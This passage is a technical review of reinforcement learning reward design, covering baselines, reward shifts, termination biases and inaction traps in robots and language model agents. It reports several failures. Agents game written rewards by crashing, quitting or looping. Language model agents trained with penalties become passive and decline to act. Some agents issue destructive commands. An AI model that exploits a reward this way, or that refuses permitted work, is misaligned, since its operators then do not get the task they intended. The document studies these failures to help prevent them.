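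Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measured committal behaviour with a committal rate. If an algorithm draws the same action at every step, its policy will usually come to favour that action, and the probability of all other actions will shrink. The committal rate describes how fast that probability shrinks. It is 2 if the probability shrinks like 1/t², infinite if it shrinks exponentially, and 0 if it never approaches zero.

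The critical value is 1. Suppose that after t pulls of a bad lever, the chance of trying another lever is 1/(t + 1). After the first pull, the chance of T more bad pulls in a row is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(T + 1). This approaches zero as T grows, so the agent is certain to try another lever eventually. If the chance of trying another lever is instead 1/(t + 1)², the corresponding product approaches one half, so half of these agents never try another lever.

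Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 when all rewards are positive. The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, so it has a positive chance of settling on any action. The ranking is reversed when every reward is known exactly, because the natural policy gradient then converges exponentially fast and the ordinary one only in proportion to 1/t.

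A low committal rate does not guarantee success. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. The natural policy gradient also has a rate of 0 if the baseline is above the best reward. It then lowers the probability of every action it takes, including the best one, so the policy never settles.

An algorithm cannot both be sure of finding the best action and converge faster than 1/t unless it has outside information that lets it treat that action differently from the rest. Mei and colleagues suggest accepting a risk of failure and running several copies. If 22 per cent of runs get stuck, as in the worst of the two-lever experiments, five independent runs will all get stuck about once in 2,000 attempts. This works if the copies fail independently and someone can measure which did best.

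They think the same trade-off explains why popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) succeed or fail depending on the random seed. The link is loose because the theorems assume rewards without noise, and PPO normally subtracts a learned estimate of the average return, which changes the committal rate.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses that case, using the average reward of the current policy as the baseline. When the agent pulls one lever nearly all the time, this average is close to that lever's reward, so the advantage of pulling it again is close to zero. In the table above, the 0.7 lever gets an advantage of only 0.005. The baseline restrains further commitment more strongly as the policy grows more one-sided, and it lowers the committal rate of the natural policy gradient from infinity to 1. The paper proves that the agent then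 reaches the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards if the step size is suitably small. Reduced variance cannot explain this result, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

An agent that is certain to leave an inferior action eventually can still take a very long time to do so. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent with 20 actions started with an 88 per cent probability of choosing an action worth about 0.95. The best action was worth about 0.97, but each try returned either −2.03 or 3.97. The agent stayed on the inferior action for about eight million steps before it switched, so an engineer who stopped the run after one million would have had good reason to think it was stuck.

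A baseline equal to the average reward also cancels any constant, because adding 5 to every reward raises the average by 5. The group mean in GRPO does the same for language models, although they can still lose variety by repeating whatever happened to succeed. But the proofs assume that the baseline is the agent's true average reward. A learned baseline that starts at zero takes time to reach that average, and if all the rewards are near 100, everything the agent tries in the meantime scores far above the baseline. The constant therefore matters most early in training, when the agent has learned the least about which actions are better.

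### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

Agents that learn values, such as Q-learners, subtract no baseline, but a constant affects them through their starting estimates. The earlier greedy agent kept pulling lever A, worth 1, and never tried lever B, worth 2. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes A worth −2 and B worth −1. If both estimates start at zero again and the learning rate is 0.3, the first pull of A lowers its estimate to −0.6. The agent then tries B, whose estimate is still zero. Three pulls lower B's estimate to −0.3, −0.51 and then −0.66, so the agent returns to A, whose estimate drops to −1.02. B's estimate can never fall below −1, so the agent pulls B every time from then on, having found the better lever without taking any random actions.

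Before the subtraction, the initial estimate of zero was too low for B, so the agent had no reason to try it. After the subtraction, zero was too high for both levers, and each reward that fell below the estimate led the agent to try the lever it had tried less.

In tasks that go on over many steps, the shift accumulates. If a designer adds b to every reward, the true value of every action in an endless task changes by

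b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers all true values by 100. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies this to neural networks, whose first estimates usually lie near zero. A negative shift puts the true values far below those estimates, so untried actions look attractive, while a positive shift puts them far above, so the agent prefers what it already knows. Lower rewards also promote exploration, and higher rewards commitment, in policy gradients with a fixed baseline.

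Sun and colleagues found that in a maze with a single reward of +1 at the far corner, a negative shift helped a Q-learner more than a bonus for rarely visited places did. A negative shift also helped a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network for its estimates, on a hill-climbing car problem and four navigation tasks. A standard curiosity bonus made the same network perform worse than it did with no bonus. The bonus was positive everywhere at the start, so it worked like a positive shift. When a constant was subtracted from it, the bonus improved performance.

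In experiments where the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, a positive shift improved performance and a negative one harmed it. Such an agent cannot test an optimistic guess about an action missing from the data, so the pessimism produced by a positive shift protects it.

The results support the predicted direction, but they give no rule for the size of the shift, and Sun and colleagues say that theoretical guidance is missing. The argument also depends on the estimates for untried actions staying near zero while those for familiar actions fall. Storing the values in a table guarantees this, but in a neural network, lowering the estimate for one action can lower the estimates for similar ones, so the optimism may fade before the agent has acted on it.

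### A case of stagnation

Nguyen and colleagues' agent is a more practical test. It tuned a search program and settled on the smallest number of candidates per round. The search problem, OneMax, is to find a hidden string of bits, and the size of the problem is the length of the string. The table gives the average number of evaluations that the best policies from training needed for the two larger sizes in the main comparison, so lower is better.

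| Constant added to each reward | Size 200 | Size 300 |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| None | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Set automatically | 1,179 | 1,830 |
| Near-optimal policy | 1,122 | 1,725 |

All three negative shifts helped and the positive one hurt, as Sun and colleagues' account predicts. Larger problems needed larger shifts, so Nguyen and colleagues set the constant automatically, at minus one fifth of the size of the median reward during an initial period of random actions. They chose one fifth by looking at which fixed shifts had worked, so it may not suit other tasks.

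The shift also changed the course of training. Without it, the agent hardly altered its policy from one check to the next. With a shift of −3 on problems of size 100, it tried many policies early and then gradually settled on a good one. Dividing the rewards by the problem size, which rescales them without adding a constant, produced some good policies early in training, but the agent later lost them.

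Optimistic starting values are probably only part of the explanation. Each round uses roughly two evaluations for every candidate and rarely improves the solution by as much as that total, so the original rewards were already mostly negative. Estimates near zero were therefore optimistic even before the constant was subtracted, yet the agent still stagnated. Subtracting the constant made the estimates more optimistic, but it may also have corrected a reward that favoured long searches. A test with a fixed number of rounds could separate the two effects.

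### Slow escape without bad luck

So far chance has played a part in every failure of a policy gradient agent, since an agent that sampled every action in exact proportion would feel no effect from the baseline. Yet a softmax policy can be slow to leave a bad action even when it follows the exact gradient. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study an example with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The exact gradient changes each preference in proportion to

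π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

Suppose the agent starts near a corner, meaning one action has nearly all the probability. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the average reward is 0.149.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.851 | +0.0085 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.751 | +0.0376 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

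The best action has the largest advantage, but the second-best is five times as likely to be chosen, so the preference for the second-best rises more than four times as fast. The agent shifts from the worst action towards the second-best. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the preference for the best action rises between five and six times as fast as the preference for the second-best, and the agent soon learns to choose the best action.

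The pull towards the second-best action gets stronger as that action becomes more likely. When the best, second-best and worst actions have probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, the average reward is 0.861. Even at this low probability, the worst action keeps the average below 0.9, so the second-best action is still better than average. Its preference rises 26 times as fast as the best action's. When the second-best action is this dominant, the best action gains on it only if the best is at least four times as likely as the worst.

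Mei and colleagues prove that the agent eventually reaches the best action, and that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/(c²t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability the agent ever gives the best action. If c is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the guarantee is a hundred times weaker. In tasks with many states, c can be exponentially small.

Noise in the rewards does little to move an agent away from a corner, where it almost always chooses the same action. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) explain why in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. The usual update multiplies r − b, the reward minus the baseline, by one minus the probability of the chosen action. When that probability is almost 1, the product is almost zero however noisy the reward. Their alternative changes only the preference of the chosen action, by the full r − b. With an exact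 baseline, it has the same average effect as the usual update, but its noise does not vanish at a corner, so the agent's preferences drift at random until it starts to try other actions.

With this update, a constant error in the baseline affects learning even on average. Garg and colleagues prove that a fixed baseline above all the rewards pulls the policy towards a mixture of actions, while one below all the rewards pushes it away from such a mixture. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a baseline of 2, the mixture chooses the three actions with probabilities of 41, 37 and 22 per cent. This is a poor final policy but a good starting point for learning. The pull fades as the agent learns the true average reward, so an initial baseline that is too high can help the agent leave a policy it is stuck in without keeping it at the mixture.

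### Delightful Policy Gradient

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, analyse a method that leaves the baseline alone and weakens the updates that cause the trap. For each action, Delightful Policy Gradient computes the "delight", which is the advantage U multiplied by the surprisal −log π(a), a measure of how unexpected the action is. It then multiplies that action's part of the gradient by a gate between 0 and 1:

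w = 1 / (1 + e^(−delight/η))

The gate is near 1 for a rare action that turns out well, near 0 for a rare action that turns out badly, and about one half for an action the agent nearly always takes. The temperature η sets how sharp the gate is. As η approaches zero, the gate passes every action with a positive advantage and blocks every action with a negative one.

The gate acts on the source of the pull, which is the rare bad action that makes the second-best action look better. When the action probabilities are 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, the preferences change as follows.

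| Action | Ordinary gradient | Gate with η = 1 | Gate with η near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.0014 | +0.0008 | +0.0010 |
| Second-best | +0.0367 | +0.0036 | +0.0009 |
| Worst | −0.0381 | −0.0043 | −0.0019 |

The sharp gate puts the best action slightly ahead. At this distance from the corner, the softer gate only cuts the second-best action's lead from 26 times to about 5. When Mei and Osband compared the methods from starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the ordinary gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to escape, and the gated method with η = 1 was far quicker. As they reduced the difference between the two best rewards from 0.5 to 0.01, the ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than 1/difference, while the gated method's stayed close to proportional to 1/difference.

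Both factors in the delight, the advantage and the surprisal, are necessary. A gate based on the advantage alone would leave a harmful action with the same fraction of its ungated influence, however rare the action became. When the surprisal is included, the action's influence falls faster than its probability and becomes negligible close enough to the corner.

Mei and Osband prove that with the sharp gate, the best action gains on the dominant one near any wrong corner, as long as it has at least a fair share of the remaining probability. If the dominant action j has probability 1 − ε at the start, there are K actions, and Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and j, then the time to draw level or leave this region is at most

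(4K / Δε) × log(π(j) / π(best))

They describe this as logarithmic, in contrast to the exponential time that the ordinary gradient may need. The bound is logarithmic in the ratio of probabilities, but ε is also in the denominator, so halving the probability left for other actions more than doubles the bound, and a policy deep in a corner is still slow to leave it.

They argue that the method reaches the best policy from almost any start, both in bandits and in tasks with a separate preference for every state and action. One step needs more support. They say that, near a corner, the starts from which the best action fails to gain have measure zero, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them. But their own condition describes a thin region of nonzero measure, where the best action's probability is below some multiple of the squared probabilities of the others. With 0.01 per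 cent on the best action, 6 per cent on the worst and the rest on the second-best, even the sharp gate favours the second-best. The conclusion may well still hold, because the worst action becomes less likely while the agent is in that region, but a start there can set the agent back before it recovers.

The guarantee ends where different situations share parameters, as they do in every neural network. Mei and Osband show this with two equally common situations and a single parameter that sets the probability p of a risky action in both. The action gives +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, and the alternative always gives 0. Taking the risk costs 45 on average, so the best available policy is never to take it, and the ordinary gradient learns exactly that. The sharp gate blocks the large negative correction, and the average change becomes proportional to

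p(1 − p)(1 − 11p)

This is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative when it is above, so the agent settles at p = 1/11. It keeps taking the risky action one time in eleven and loses about 4 per decision on average. With η = 1, it settles at about 0.116 and loses slightly more. The rule was designed to free agents from one learning trap, but it creates another because it gives rare penalties less weight even when they are the most important thing to learn.

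Mei and Osband regard the example as a limit of the theory, not a reason to avoid the method. In support, they trained a network to label every image of a handwritten digit as the same wrong digit for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then let it learn from a reward of 1 for each correct answer. After 10,000 steps of this retraining, the gated method's error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, while the ordinary gradient's error grew steadily with the length of the bad training. The results were averaged over 100 runs for each setting, so they are good evidence that the method can help a network with shared parameters recover from bad training. But a wrong label during retraining earned 0, not a large penalty, so the test does not cover tasks where an action that is mildly useful in one situation is disastrous in another.

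## How penalties teach agents to do nothing or to quit

Designers usually intend penalties on steps or moves as a mild push to be quick or careful. But a penalty on every step also gives an agent a reason to end the episode early if it can, even by crashing, and a penalty only on moves gives it a reason to stop moving.

### When crashing pays better than finishing

Suppose a driving agent loses 1 per step, loses 10 if it crashes, and gains 20 for reaching a goal 40 steps away. A perfect drive earns 20 − 40 = −20, while crashing at once earns about −10. The agent is therefore right to crash under the written reward. This is a reward-optimal trap, and a better learner would only find the nearest wall sooner. Leaving aside the cost of the step in which the agent crashes, finishing is the better choice when

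crash penalty > (cost per step × steps to the goal) − goal reward

In this example the crash penalty has to exceed 20, so a penalty of 30 corrects the reward, but it may still not help an agent that cannot drive yet. Suppose episodes stop after 100 steps, and an agent that misses the goal wanders until then.

| | Crash costs 10 | Crash costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at once | −10 | −30 |
| Drive to the goal | −20 | −20 |
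| Wander for 100 steps | −100 | −100 |

An agent that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise wanders earns −100 + 80p on average. This is more than the −30 from crashing only if p is above 0.875, so a beginner does better by crashing. With the higher penalty, crashing is no longer the optimal policy, but an agent that always crashes immediately gets no practice at driving and never learns to reach the goal.

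Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, give two conditions that together rule out the reward-optimal trap when there is no noise or discounting. The penalty for breaking a constraint must exceed the goal reward, and the total running cost of a successful run must stay below the goal reward. Success then always earns more than zero, while crashing or doing nothing never does. The original driving example fails both conditions. With a crash penalty of 30, it still fails the running-cost condition, but finishing earns more than crashing. This is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

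The theorem also excludes any extra reward for getting closer to the goal, so the agent earns nothing positive until it first reaches it. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical on its own and first train the agent on easier versions of the problem.

### Why ending an episode is not neutral

An agent receives nothing after an episode ends, which affects its return as if every later reward were zero. Ending the episode therefore lowers the return of an agent that would otherwise keep earning +1 per step, and raises it for one that would keep earning −1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for a theoretical agent that knows its environment and plans perfectly. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome for the agent. If they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent takes any action that is certain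 to cause it. The paper suggests that designers could use this as a tripwire to make a dangerously intelligent agent shut itself down.

The problem is easy to overlook in imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and nobody writes a reward by hand. In a common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the agent. Programmers turn D into a reward with one of two formulas:

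−log(1 − D), which is never negative

log D, which is never positive

Both formulas reward the agent for resembling the expert, but *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that they create different biases. The positive formula creates a survival bias, because the agent receives a reward for every extra step and so prolongs the episode. The negative formula creates a termination bias, because the agent can stop the penalties by ending the episode.

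Their example has two states and a goal, and the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it finishes. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With base-10 logarithms, the positive formula turns these into rewards of 0.30, 0.48 and 0. If γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent earns more by going back once than by copying the expert exactly.

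Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when endless looping pays. They assume a discriminator that gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one and collect

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

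Looping earns more once γ exceeds 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On robot-arm tasks that reward speed, the same reward formula with a trained discriminator failed completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

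Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two small tests for these biases. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did well on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. All three implemented the same algorithm and learned from an optimal expert, so a good score on a task with variable episode length may reflect a programmer's choice of formula.

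### Giving the end state a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, which the discriminator scores like any other. An expert who has finished stays in that state, so staying there resembles expert behaviour and earns a reward at every step. In the example with two states and a goal, suppose the end state gives 0.30 per step and the other rewards stay the same. The direct route then earns 30.3 and the detour 30.0, because the detour reaches the end state two steps later. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

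The value of staying in the end state forever is its reward divided by 1 − γ, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly made training much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) later used the formula in a related method, which gives the end state the highest possible reward in the expert's data and the lowest possible reward in the agent's. The paper shows that the formula leads to the same value estimates as learning the end state's value step by step.

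A single end state is a problem when an episode can end in several ways. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid tasks, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava. Both endings lead to the same end state, so its learned reward does not help the agent tell them apart. On three tasks with good and bad endings, both the repaired method and the always-negative formula led agents to settle on poor policies.

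Jena and colleagues propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With their simplified discriminator, a wrong action now earns a reward of −R, so neither looping nor quitting earns more than following the expert. This reward outperformed the alternatives on the tasks with several endings, although they ran each setting only three times and used their own version of the repaired method.

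Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness in this formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The proof does not cover this problem because it assumes that expert actions earn a fixed positive reward from the start. The experiments do not rule it out either, because reaching the goal ended the episode in every task. In a task like Hopper, where ending the episode is always a failure, the early bias could do more harm.

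If success is the only way to end an episode, a simpler repair is enough. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the problem in robots that handle objects, where positive learned rewards encourage the robot to keep going and never complete the task. Its remedy is to shift all the rewards below zero. If the robot could also end the episode by dropping the object, the same shift would give it a reason to drop it.

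*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) extends the argument to ordinary value learning. Terminal states are usually given a value of zero, which the paper describes as too low when all rewards are positive and too high when all are negative. It deliberately sets the value low to discourage quitting. This is a correction only if the designer wants the agent to avoid ending the episode. If the task really is over, zero is the true value, and any incentive to quit comes from the rewards.

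### When standing still pays better than trying

Suppose instead that each move carries a penalty of 0.1, standing still carries none, and reaching a goal 50 moves away earns 10. A skilled agent earns 10 − 5 = +5. An agent that makes 50 moves and reaches the goal 2 per cent of the time earns 0.2 − 5 = −4.8 on average, so it can improve immediately by standing still and earning 0. Trying is better than standing still only if it succeeds more than half the time, and an agent that stands still never gets the practice it needs to reach that rate. This is a learning trap because the best policy under the written reward is to walk to the goal.

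Some beginners will still learn the task, because an agent that succeeds early and learns quickly from that success may become skilled before it stops moving. But beginners are penalised for moving in every episode and see that moving can be worthwhile in only one in fifty.

In Continuous Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car in a valley must swing back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. Gymnasium's official documentation, *Mountain Car Continuous*, specifies a reward of +100 for reaching the top and a penalty of 0.1a² per step, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. An episode lasts at most 999 steps, so a car that accelerates fully throughout and fails receives a total penalty of 99.9, while a car that never accelerates receives no penalty.

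Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *GEP-PG* that the agent learns the task only if it reaches the top soon enough for the goal reward to overcome the tendency to stop accelerating. They found that DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, failed on the problem. Their method first tries many varied policies without regard to reward, then trains DDPG on the stored results. This worked better, as one would expect if the penalty had been discouraging exploration.

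Discounting can produce a milder form of inaction. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a walking robot that is rewarded at the end of each episode for reaching a target and penalised throughout, more heavily while it walks. With γ = 0.99, for example, a penalty counts only 37 per cent as much if the robot postpones it by 100 steps. The final reward comes at a fixed time, so the robot maximises its discounted reward by standing still at first and leaving late. More training would therefore not remove the stalling, and the designers added a penalty for it.

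Other designers reward the robot for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, with +500 for the exit, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. A small reward for speed and turning discourages freezing. The robot also earns this reward by driving in circles, so the exit reward has to exceed the total it could earn by moving until time runs out. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict because it guides the agent without changing which policy is best.

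### Reducing a reward without making it negative

An agent can also learn to stand still from positive rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to drive in a simulated city. They first used a popular reward from an earlier system called Roach, which adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. A stationary car can score well on position and orientation, and at a red light it also scores well on speed. Some agents learned to wait through short green lights and collect the easy reward during the next red light.

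When Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples averaged in each update from 256 to 1,024, the agents got stuck standing still on many routes, and their average driving score fell from 34 to 2. The researchers suspect that averaging more samples removed noise that had helped the agents leave poor policies. By the end of training, the agents had started to accelerate but could not steer, so longer training might have solved the problem.

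One alternative rewards only progress along the route and multiplies that reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for each minor offence, such as speeding. If progress is worth 1 and an offence carries a penalty of 2, adding them gives −1, which is worse than the 0 for standing still. Multiplying by a factor of 0.3 instead gives 0.3, so the agent still does better by driving badly than by standing still. The factors for mistakes that an agent cannot avoid early in training, such as uncomfortable driving, must stay above zero, because otherwise it would receive no reward.

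A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 from the reward, compared with 100 available for the whole route. This penalty is too small to deter the agent from starting to drive. Survival bias helps here, because an agent that collides also loses the positive rewards left in the episode. With this reward, the larger number of samples raised the score from 21 to 38, and a much longer training run reached 64. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a similar design that multiplies the reward for progress by factors between 0.1 and 1, so poor driving reduces that reward without making it negative.

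### Penalties for language model agents

A language model that makes phone calls or resolves complaints for someone has to follow rules as well as complete the task. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studied how to teach such rules with penalties without making the model passive. Models trained only on the outcome solved simple administration and customer-service tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode, because following the rules did not affect whether they succeeded.

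Penalties can teach an agent to do nothing when training compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does. Suppose four attempts all fail, and each broken rule subtracts 1 from the reward. One attempt did nothing and broke no rules, two broke one rule each, and one broke two. The rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −2, which give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes doing nothing more likely.

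Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. The trap is reward-optimal if the penalty is the only reward, because doing nothing then scores best. It is a learning trap if success is also rewarded but the model almost never succeeds. A question-answering model can do nothing by declining to answer, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses collapse into this behaviour.

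Li and Shi tested five training signals on a 30-billion-parameter model that proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. With only a penalty for faulty steps, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. With all three signals that had no penalty, the model kept succeeding in every run. When Li and Shi combined the penalty with credit for good steps, two runs collapsed and one reached full success.

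Combining penalties with a reward for the outcome gave better results. TerminalBench is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. On these tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters trained only on the outcome committed 3.71 violations, such as destructive commands, per episode. With the penalty added, violations fell to 0.66 per episode and productive actions rose from about 4 to 13.

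The penalty therefore reduced harm without making the model passive. But the success rate was only 12 per cent with the outcome reward alone and 10 per cent with the penalty, so this test cannot show whether a capable model would still succeed as often. The evidence that it would comes from the simpler administration and customer-service tasks, where success stayed high and violations fell almost to zero.

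Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. A model can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action. For example, penalise a call made before authentication and reward the authentication.
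4. Make sure the model sometimes tries the correct action, and that it cannot earn the credit by faking it.

A few demonstrations can get a model to try a correct action that it never tries on its own. In one task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, or the write failed without warning. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success, but a single demonstration raised success to 100 per cent.

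Fixed rules also worked better than the model's own judgement. When a copy of the model decided which actions to penalise, the agent committed about 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under fixed rules, and never completed the task. Li and Shi blame these results on the copy's false alarms, which made up about 6 per cent of its penalties. Average success with fixed rules was 33 per cent, but the spread matches one successful run and two failures, so the advantage in task success is uncertain.

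The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the outcome reward keeps a model active. A model with 8 billion parameters fixed essentially none of the software bugs in one set, so the outcome reward gave it no signal. With penalties and credits, its productive actions still rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. The credits directly rewarded actions such as running tests, so they probably kept the model active.

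The rules also have to suit the task. In an airline customer-service test, general rules, such as reading a record before changing it, made the model passive within a few rounds of training because it could comply by never attempting a risky action. Rules based on the airline's own policy kept the model from becoming passive, but on average they did not produce better results than training on the outcome alone.

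### Learned helplessness as an analogy

Shahid compares an agent's collapse after repeated punishment to learned helplessness, in which animals stop trying to escape something unpleasant once they learn that their actions make no difference. The comparison inspired the Agency Circuit, an addition to a deep Q-network that detects a state resembling helplessness and intervenes.

The test uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth +10. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary step and 1 for hitting a wall. Every action in a five-by-five trap zone in the middle brings a larger penalty than an ordinary step. An ordinary deep Q-network almost never reached the goal within the 500 steps allowed, and neither did one with a curiosity bonus. Shahid expects this bonus to fade once the agent can predict the punishment. With the Agency Circuit, the agent learned to leave the trap and reached a high success rate,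 averaged over ten runs.

The circuit uses the last 50 steps to predict how much punishment the next 20 will bring, and turns this into a helplessness score h between 0 and 1. It also keeps a control score c. It intervenes when

h × (1 − c) > 0.8

provided that the agent is in the trap zone and the circuit has not intervened in the previous ten steps. It then replaces the agent's chosen move with a "micro-action", meant to restore a sense of agency. The control score jumps towards 1 and afterwards shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step.

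The comparison favours the circuit, because the programmer gives it the trap's location, which the other agents have to learn. Its micro-actions are just the four standard moves (up, down, left and right) chosen at random, and the ordinary agents already make at least 10 per cent of their moves at random during training.

The published settings make the result harder to explain. Once c is close to 1, it takes about 320 steps to fall below 0.2, and the circuit cannot intervene again until it does. The circuit can so make only about two random moves in an episode of 500 steps, compared with about 50 for an ordinary agent exploring at the 10 per cent rate. If the tests switched off ordinary exploration, even one random move could break a repetitive loop, but that move could come from any source. Shahid does not report a comparison with an agent given the same number of extra random moves, which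 would show whether the helplessness score contributes anything.

The paper also gives two different values for the penalty in the trap, −0.1 per action in the text and −2.0 in a diagram of the grid. At −0.1, walking straight across the zone brings a total penalty of about 0.5, which is small compared with the goal's reward of 10. At −2.0, the total is about 10, as large as the reward, so a good agent would go round if it could. Staying in the trap is a mistake at either value, but entering it may be a mistake only at −2.0.

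The agents in this test cannot stand still, so their "inaction" consists of moving in repetitive loops. Their moves work normally inside the trap, whereas an animal with learned helplessness has learned that nothing it does matters. Shahid also tested trained agents in a trap where any action sends the agent back to the start. The agent with the circuit still succeeded often, but its micro-actions cannot explain this because every move in that trap has the same effect. The paper includes no test of the ordinary agents on the grid without a trap, so they may have failed because the goal was hard to find.

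## Successes, failures and the loss of variety in language models

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known results or code with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO or a similar method then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) of successful attempts more likely and those of failures less likely. Developers hope that the model will apply its methods to new problems, so they want it to keep several ways of approaching a problem. However, training often narrows the model to a few solutions, which researchers call entropy collapse.

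Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, averaged over the tokens it writes. It is usually given in nats. For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.3 nats corresponds to probabilities of about 91 and 9 per cent, and 0.02 nats to about 99.7 and 0.3 per cent.

Under the written reward, a correct attempt earns 1 however often the model has written it before, so a model can lose variety on a problem and still earn the maximum by repeating one correct solution. On a problem the model has not solved, the same loss of variety is a learning trap, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group takes the same wrong route.

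### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30 per cent of the time. Model A has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 50 per cent. Model B has a pass@1 of only 30 per cent but a pass@10 of 97 per cent, because it has some chance on every problem.

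Pass@k is an imperfect measure of variety because it also rises when a model gets better at everything, and at large k it includes more successes from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a hundred blind guesses would include the right one about 10 per cent of the time. Code that must pass a set of tests is much harder to guess.

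### Positive and negative gradient mass

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, separate the push from successes and the push from failures. If each success has weight w₊, each failure has weight w₋, and the model solves the problem with probability p, then

positive mass = w₊ × p

negative mass = w₋ × (1 − p)

Decugis and colleagues start from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Multiplying the size of each advantage by the share of attempts that receive it gives a mass of 0.1875 for both successes and failures, so the update is balanced. To change only this balance, they divide the failures' advantages by a number δ.

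| δ | Success | Each failure | Sum over four attempts | Predicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
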